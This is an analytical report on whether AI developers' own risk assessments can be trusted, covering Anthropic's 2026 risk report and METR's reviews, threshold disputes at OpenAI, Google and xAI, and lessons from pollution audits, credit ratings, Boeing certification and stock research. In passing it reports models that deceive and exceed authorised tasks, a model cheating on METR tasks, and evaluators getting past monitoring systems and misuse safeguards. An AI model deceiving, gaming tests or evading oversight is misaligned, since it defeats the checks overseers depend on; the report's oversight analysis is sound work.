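Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, although neither went above "low". One covers serious misbehaviour by its models. The other covers known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic raised it after disclosing a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. A company determined to look safe could have described the gap more vaguely or left it out, so the disclosure is evidence of candour. But the gap also shows that an honest developer can be wrong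 about its safeguards for almost a year.

An outside review of the section on misbehaviour, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. The METR reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or deleted passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

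The section on automated research caused more disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

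Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate. But that estimate was just below 2, the number in Anthropic's threshold, so the true value could have been on either side. The public statement left out this uncertainty, which the private wording conveyed, and the omission favored the company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These positions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models can cross it before the danger becomes serious.

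### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published that review on 5 November 2026, together with a much larger assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

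| Estimate | Current pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

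A reader who saw only the published figures could reasonably believe that the pace had barely changed. METR's greater confidence depends on other evidence, most of which Anthropic deleted from the public version. According to METR, Anthropic said it had deleted confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish acknowledged that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

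This defence is plausible, since the evidence concerned methods for building models faster. If competitors copied them, Anthropic would lose money and the whole industry might speed up. But the evidence most useful to competitors is also what outsiders need to check whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The public now has to trust METR much more than it did in 2025, when the deletions were small. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the access Anthropic had given and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

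Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so it could neither confirm nor question the company's account. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest involving a member of its team, who had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

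Self-reported productivity was a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had described the evidence on how much an earlier model sped up work as extremely limited.

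Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that a figure like 12 is at least compatible with progress twice as fast overall. Better methods are only one source of progress, so AI would have to make methods improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She puts the figure nearer ten today, because good ideas get harder to find. But if labour's weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would require labour to speed up only 3.7 times instead of 6.3. The agreement with the polls may therefore be a coincidence.

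Anthropic's private estimate in August was much closer to METR's later conclusion than outsiders' forecasts were. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In this case the developer's knowledge seems to have outweighed any bias in its internal assessment, and the larger problem was what it told the public.

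In its securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models. This was a legitimate basis because the rule covers expected as well as observed progress. It also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its models had already done so in July.

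### Disputed thresholds at other developers

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, complained that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the rating should also have triggered safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Gallagher notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

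OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't think this one could. This is partly reasonable, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to cause serious damage. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure this ability, so the safeguards might never take effect. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Mowshowitz, concluded that the original wording was clear.

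OpenAI wrote the rule, so it was responsible for any ambiguity in the wording. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it for much the same reason. No outside body could settle the dispute before the release.

The Midas Project found similar problems at Google. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations when performance improves materially. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later said that Google had done additional evaluations. A week later Google released a new model, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on that model.

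Elon Musk's company xAI set an unusually clear limit, promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Another xAI model later scored 49%.

The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often developers keep them. A more systematic test would compare how many reported results fall just below developers' thresholds with how many fall just above. If far more fall just below, developers are probably adjusting the tests, the models or how they interpret the results. xAI's 49% and Anthropic's estimate of just below 2 fit that pattern, but two examples are far too few to establish it. Adjusting a model would be welcome if it made the model more honest in general, but worrying if it only improved the score.

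Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from Anthropic about automated research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and when Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google listed its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached in its documentation for Argon.

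The two companies may differ because Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research, or because Google has more old code and more layers of approval. They also measure progress with different indices, which they chose themselves. But The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with "no significant speed-up" unless the situation changed in the intervening weeks or AI became important without making progress faster than before. It suits a company to report "no significant speed-up" when it is explaining why it hasn't crossed a threshold, and to call AI "a major factor" when it is promoting its models.

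### Models that developers held back

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite their commercial interest in releasing it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

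This is good evidence that an internal assessment can stop a launch at a large developer. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that mostly affects strangers. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would soon complain. By the reasoning in the release example, the company bears a large share of the harm when its model deletes a customer's files, but perhaps a small share when someone uses the model to attack a hospital. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

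Anthropic's recent decisions are harder to explain by product quality. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

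These measures delay revenue while competitors keep working, so they are stronger evidence that a company means what it says than a statement of concern would be. Their effect on safety may still be small. The research group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress.

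Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 for internal use is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or so useful to competitors that Anthropic would rather not share it. Only withholding it because it is too dangerous would clearly count as putting safety ahead of sales.

Outsiders also hear mainly about the launches that developers stop. To tell whether commercial interests affect developers' decisions, they would need a record of every decision, including the estimated risk and the money at stake. It would be evidence of bias if developers approved valuable models but held back less valuable ones that were equally risky. Some difference would be justified, though, because a more valuable model may also benefit its users more.

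### Reasons to exaggerate the danger

A developer may also gain by making a model sound dangerous. Someone who hears that a model could find flaws in any bank's software, or build its own successor, is likely to conclude that it is extremely capable. In a document for prospective investors, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Some of them would have seen rapid progress as a reason to invest. But a company selling shares also has a legal reason to warn about every serious risk, because investors may sue over one it omits.

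The METR reviews don't suggest that Anthropic has exaggerated its acceleration. In August, its public wording implied slightly less acceleration than its private figures did, and in November, METR's estimate was close to the threshold that Anthropic then said it had met. Exaggeration is more likely where nobody outside the company has seen the data, or where an alarming claim doesn't commit the company to any action. Issuing a dramatic warning with a launch can bring publicity, and it costs the company much less than delaying the launch would.

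A developer can also exaggerate a model's abilities while understating its risks. A risk rating depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the most profitable message is that the model is extraordinarily powerful and the company has it under control. Readers therefore have equal reason to doubt large claims about the model's abilities and reassuring claims about its safeguards, and can't correct for the developer's interests simply by assuming that every danger is worse than the developer says.

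## Evidence from pollution audits, credit ratings, aircraft and stock research

Changing who picks, pays or employs an assessor can make assessments more honest, but most of the evidence comes from outside AI. The strongest evidence is from an experiment on factory pollution in India. The evidence from credit ratings, aircraft and stock research is less conclusive, but those assessments, like AI safety assessments, involve more judgement than pollution audits do.

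### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing a false report. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

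In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

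Near the end, the researchers also rechecked factories that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that only 41% were. The auditors had reported most factories as just inside the limit, where a report attracts little attention.

| Readings at 75% to 100% of the particle limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
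|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. Their honesty evidently depended on the system they were working under, so the improvement can't be explained mainly by better auditors volunteering for the new one.

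Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

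The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times. More truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

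The experiment can't show which of the four changes worked, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would mean splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, which is too few per group to give clear answers. The changes may also depend on one another. Paying auditors a flat fee from a central pool does little good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor can collect the fee without measuring anything if nobody checks.

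The bonus for accuracy probably made auditors more truthful, though there is only one piece of evidence for this. Reported pollution at factories in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the comparison group. The researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

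Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. Gujarat's regulator was persuaded and in 2012 approved random assignment, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, which took effect in January 2015 (3ie, 2019). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now picks the auditor, without input from factories or officials. India's national Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), also provide for random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). None of this shows that the benefits last, since the experiment ran for two years and the people doing the rechecks could eventually start colluding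 with the auditors.

Rechecking would work for some AI assessments. A second team can run the same dangerous-capability test on the same version of a model and compare scores, much as the engineers remeasured wastewater. This has to happen quickly because Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. But a second measurement can't establish whether a developer was right to call the risk of catastrophe "very low". AI developers also write and revise their own thresholds, whereas in Gujarat the government set fixed numerical limits.

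AI evaluation also differs from pollution auditing in the expertise it requires. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were active, and one team could audit up to 15 factories. If each factory has a 20% chance of a recheck, a team with 15 factories has a 96% chance of facing at least one. An AI evaluator with two clients would have only a 36% chance, so a regulator would need to recheck most of the evaluator's work to have a similar effect. Random assignment also achieves less when only a few organisations can do the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as evaluators of AI developers would.

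### When borrowers pay for their credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest rating agencies, originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and S&P followed in July 1974.

Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category, and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't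 explain this, because Moody's was rating the same ones. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. A company that pays for its rating may also give the agency more information. The comparison with Moody's can't settle whether S&P's ratings got worse, since issuers were paying Moody's too. S&P may have joined Moody's in inflating clients' ratings, or it may have stopped rating companies too harshly.

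Evidence from before the 2008 financial crisis is less ambiguous. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first, and it can get the top rating, AAA, even if many of the loans are risky. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the share of 916 CDOs that one agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points higher on average. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the model's share was 42.6% and the actual share was 69.4%.

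Factors that could have justified departing from the model, such as a skilled manager or extra insurance, didn't explain the analysts' adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later.

Agencies eventually cut to junk over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The subcommittee also found internal emails about adjusting numbers "to preserve market share", at a time when an agency could earn up to $750,000 for rating one collateralized debt obligation. The scale of the downgrades doesn't prove that fees were the cause. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) puts much of the blame on statistical models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting together in a bad economy. An honest agency using such a model would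 also have awarded far too many AAA ratings. But that error can't explain the upward adjustments Griffin and Tang found, because analysts made those adjustments to the model's results.

### Shopping for a rating, and agencies that give way

In rating shopping, a bond issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most favourable rating, so the published rating tends to be too high even if every agency is unbiased. A developer that tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits in the same way. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found rating shopping among corporate bonds, especially complex ones, although investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher interest.

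In rating catering, an agency relaxes its standards to keep the client. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish this from rating shopping, in which agencies keep to their standards and issuers choose the most favorable ratings. They found that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one AAA rating. If issuers had only been shopping, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer. The agencies also seemed to respond to each other. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P raised its own figure by about 7% beyond its model's result. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted by 3.5%.

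Investors had paid extra for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with two ratings, but the added reassurance turned out to be worthless. A second assessor adds little if it knows what the first is likely to conclude and the client can drop whichever is stricter. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank could pay a small fee to end its contract with a rating agency and keep the unwanted rating secret.

S&P and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over their crisis-era ratings and promised to protect the quality of their work. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested whether the agencies had changed, using loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. On a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost the company up to about $225,000 a year. When the cost of a downgrade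 was one standard deviation higher, agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade the borrower in a given quarter. The effect persisted when they compared different periods of the same loan, so it isn't just a result of healthier companies choosing these loans. They found no sign that the effect weakened after the settlements.

The banks that made these loans charged more when a downgrade would be costly, which suggests that they knew about the bias. They also sold such loans on more often, to investors who demanded less compensation for the bias. The least informed investors probably bore most of the harm.

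Charging investors instead of issuers hasn't clearly solved the problem. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors have their own interest in ratings, because many are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds but want high returns. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

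An organisation that evaluates AI models for a fee would depend even more on its clients than a rating agency does, because there are only a few leading developers. The evidence from loans also supports Karnofsky's worry about Anthropic's old commitment to pause, since agencies were most reluctant to give bad news when it would cost the client most. The comparison understates the problem in AI in one respect, because evaluators of catastrophic AI risk mostly lack the feedback available on credit ratings. Thousands of borrowers are rated and some default every year, so researchers can eventually find out which ratings were too high, yet agencies still catered to clients.

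### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers on it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees. They owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and their promotion depended on Boeing's managers.

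Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The final report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

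The conflict of interest was only part of the failure. A panel of international aviation authorities reported in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that didn't communicate enough, so the agency never properly examined the system as a whole. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation defended delegation. It considered the certification system effective overall and doubted that treating the 737 MAX as an entirely new design would necessarily have made it safer. Boeing's delegates had also approved work on aircraft with good safety records. The 737 MAX case shows how pressure and poor communication can let a danger through, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often delegation leads to bad decisions.

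Congress kept the system of delegation but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. The manufacturer's managers may not interfere with the selected individuals' work. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind critical design features, including those about how pilots will respond, before it delegates decisions about those features.

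Boeing still employs the people who check its designs. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect their salaries and furlough ranking. The panel relied on documents, surveys and interviews, which are good evidence of whether staff feel free to speak, but can't show whether they now approve fewer unsafe designs.

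AI companies also rely on insiders, but their safety staff usually work only for the company. Boeing's delegates had a legal duty to a regulator and detailed rules to apply, so an AI developer that assesses its own model has fewer safeguards than Boeing had. Boeing's system failed on a new feature, where an old assumption about pilots was wrong. Most of a commercial aircraft is made of familiar parts with long records, while a new AI model can acquire abilities that its developer has never had to assess. Aviation regulators can also learn from flight recorders and public crash investigations, which have no close equivalent when a model misbehaves inside a company.

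### Separating stock analysts from investment bankers

In the 1990s, large American banks employed analysts to tell investors which shares to buy. They also earned fees by helping companies sell shares and arrange mergers, and a company was more likely to hire a bank whose analyst praised its stock. After investigations into biased research, ten banks agreed in April 2003 to a settlement worth about $1.4 billion. They could no longer base analysts' pay on investment banking revenue or take analysts to meetings held to win banking clients. Analysts and bankers could discuss certain matters only with a compliance officer or lawyer present. The banks also had to provide customers with independent research for five years.

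Analysts did become less optimistic. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) reported that "buy" recommendations fell from 74% of all recommendations in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" recommendations rose from 2% to 17%. The settlement can't have caused most of that change, because it had barely taken effect by then. Share prices had collapsed over the same period, and industry rules introduced in 2002 made banks disclose how many of their recommendations were positive.

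A better test is whether analysts still favoured their own banks' clients. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that, after the reforms, a bank's business with a company no longer made its analysts more likely to issue an optimistic recommendation, though they were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared the banks in the settlement with others that had to follow only the new industry rules. Bias fell substantially at the banks in the settlement but persisted at the others. Both groups faced the same stock market, so this is fairly good evidence that the settlement worked. It doesn't show that separating the staff was the reason, because the banks in the settlement had also been fined, had received bad publicity and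 knew that regulators were watching them.

The settlement also didn't keep analysts out of banking permanently. In 2014 the industry's regulator, FINRA, fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for using analysts in 2010 to compete for a role in a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us.

Although the recommendations became less biased, Kadan and colleagues found that their total information value fell. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many firms had replaced a five-level scale with a three-level one. If a bank combines "strong buy" and "buy" into a single category, investors can no longer tell which shares its analysts like best, even if every recommendation is honest.

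The closest parallel in AI is a safety team whose pay and promotion depend on colleagues who want to release a model. The analysts' experience suggests that a firewall could reduce this bias if someone outside the company enforced it. But isolation would probably hamper a safety team more than it hampered the analysts. An analyst can learn a great deal from a company's published accounts, and can check her forecasts against its share price and the work of competitors who cover the same stock. A safety team gets much of its information from the people who trained the model, and outsiders may be unable to check its conclusion. A developer could also respond to stricter rules as the banks did, by using broader categories. For example, if Anthropic had merged "very low" and "low", its risk ratings would not have shown the increase it reported in 2026.

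## Who chooses, pays and gives access to outside evaluators

The law required factories in Gujarat to have an audit, but AI developers can usually refuse one. Anyone who wants to test an unreleased model therefore needs the developer's permission. As a result, an outside evaluator may depend on a developer even if it takes none of the developer's money.

### What evaluators need from developers

An evaluator may want a version of the model without safeguards, because if the model refuses dangerous requests, the evaluator may not see what it is able to do. The evaluator may also want to read the model's private reasoning to look for deception. Long tests use a lot of computing power, which developers often provide free. In return, the evaluator usually signs a confidentiality agreement and may need the developer's consent to publish its findings.

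An outside evaluator that has assessed one model needs the developer to invite it back for the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage evaluators from reporting findings that could lose them future access. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per assessment and hopes for four more from the same developer. If a critical report raises the chance of losing all four from 10% to 40%, it costs the evaluator $600,000 in expected revenue, which is more than the fee for the report.

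Developers also decide what outsiders examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says its members choose the timing and depth of outside assessments to suit the model, its uses, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Some choice makes sense because testing a weak model thoroughly would waste the time of scarce experts. But a developer could also use this freedom to invite tests only where it expects to do well.

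### METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that METR would accept such donations within limits and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

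METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its updates page, so losing any one developer's goodwill would probably not threaten its finances. That developer's data would be harder to replace. When METR studied research at Anthropic, Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This lets readers know that they are seeing only part of the evidence, although METR found some deletions hard to describe without revealing secrets.

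METR depends on developers for access but has still criticised them. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and three weeks working with Redwood Research to attack OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both. Dependent evaluators can therefore publish critical findings, but outsiders can't tell how often they soften their reports or avoid a subject, because the earlier drafts aren't public.

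Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks developers to pay the market rate because it wants evaluation to become a sustainable industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to favour a developer, but Apollo is still paid by the developers it evaluates and has a reason to want them to hire it again.

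Relying on donations also carries risks for evaluators, because donors who worry about AI catastrophe may prefer to support evaluators that find cause for concern, and they can stop giving.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo were at the time. Taxpayers' money protects it from commercial pressure, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may hesitate to criticise them. The institute has also relied on developers' cooperation. When it tested the safeguards against misuse for hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. The institute still found a single method that got past the safeguards on all of them, so OpenAI's choice of requests did not prevent an embarrassing result.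 If the safeguards had blocked every request, the result would have been weaker evidence, because it would not have shown how the model handled requests OpenAI had not thought of.

### OpenAI's contracts and its 2026 guidance

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their work before publication, which it says is to protect secrets and check facts.

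The contract excerpts that OpenAI published give it broader power than that. One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval for any publication and does not limit its reasons for refusing. Another lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version of a model without approval. OpenAI's control is therefore strongest before a launch, when a warning could still affect the decision to release the model. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better for readers in one respect, because METR could at least announce that something was missing.

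Outside reviewers have also led OpenAI to change its work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. This was too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, so OpenAI asked some to review its methods instead. It changed the training in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others.

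OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about method. It recommends that every report specify whether the test measures a model's best performance, compares models or tries to defeat safeguards, because each calls for a different test setup. It also recommends that reports give the computing budget and explain how the evaluators checked for errors.

In one of the guidance's examples, a test by the UK institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising, so the score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. In another, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after discounting the tasks on which the model had cheated. The first correction makes a model look more capable and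 the second makes it look less capable, so the guidance isn't simply a way to get lower danger ratings.

OpenAI asks anyone measuring its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, and advises evaluators on getting the best performance. This helps prevent a weak test from making a model look safe. An evaluator should still try its own setups, because a developer that wanted a low score could give poor advice. The guidance doesn't cover who should choose or pay the evaluator.

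### Evaluation firms that developers buy

In 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data and also ranks models. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to test AI applications for security flaws. Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, the tests that Promptfoo's staff run on OpenAI's models are first-party assessments, even if the report carries Promptfoo's name. This is true even when a developer buys such a company for its engineers or technology and has no wish to influence its results. Promptfoo's main tool is open source, so outsiders can inspect and change the tests, but OpenAI has the most say over which tests the staff build next.

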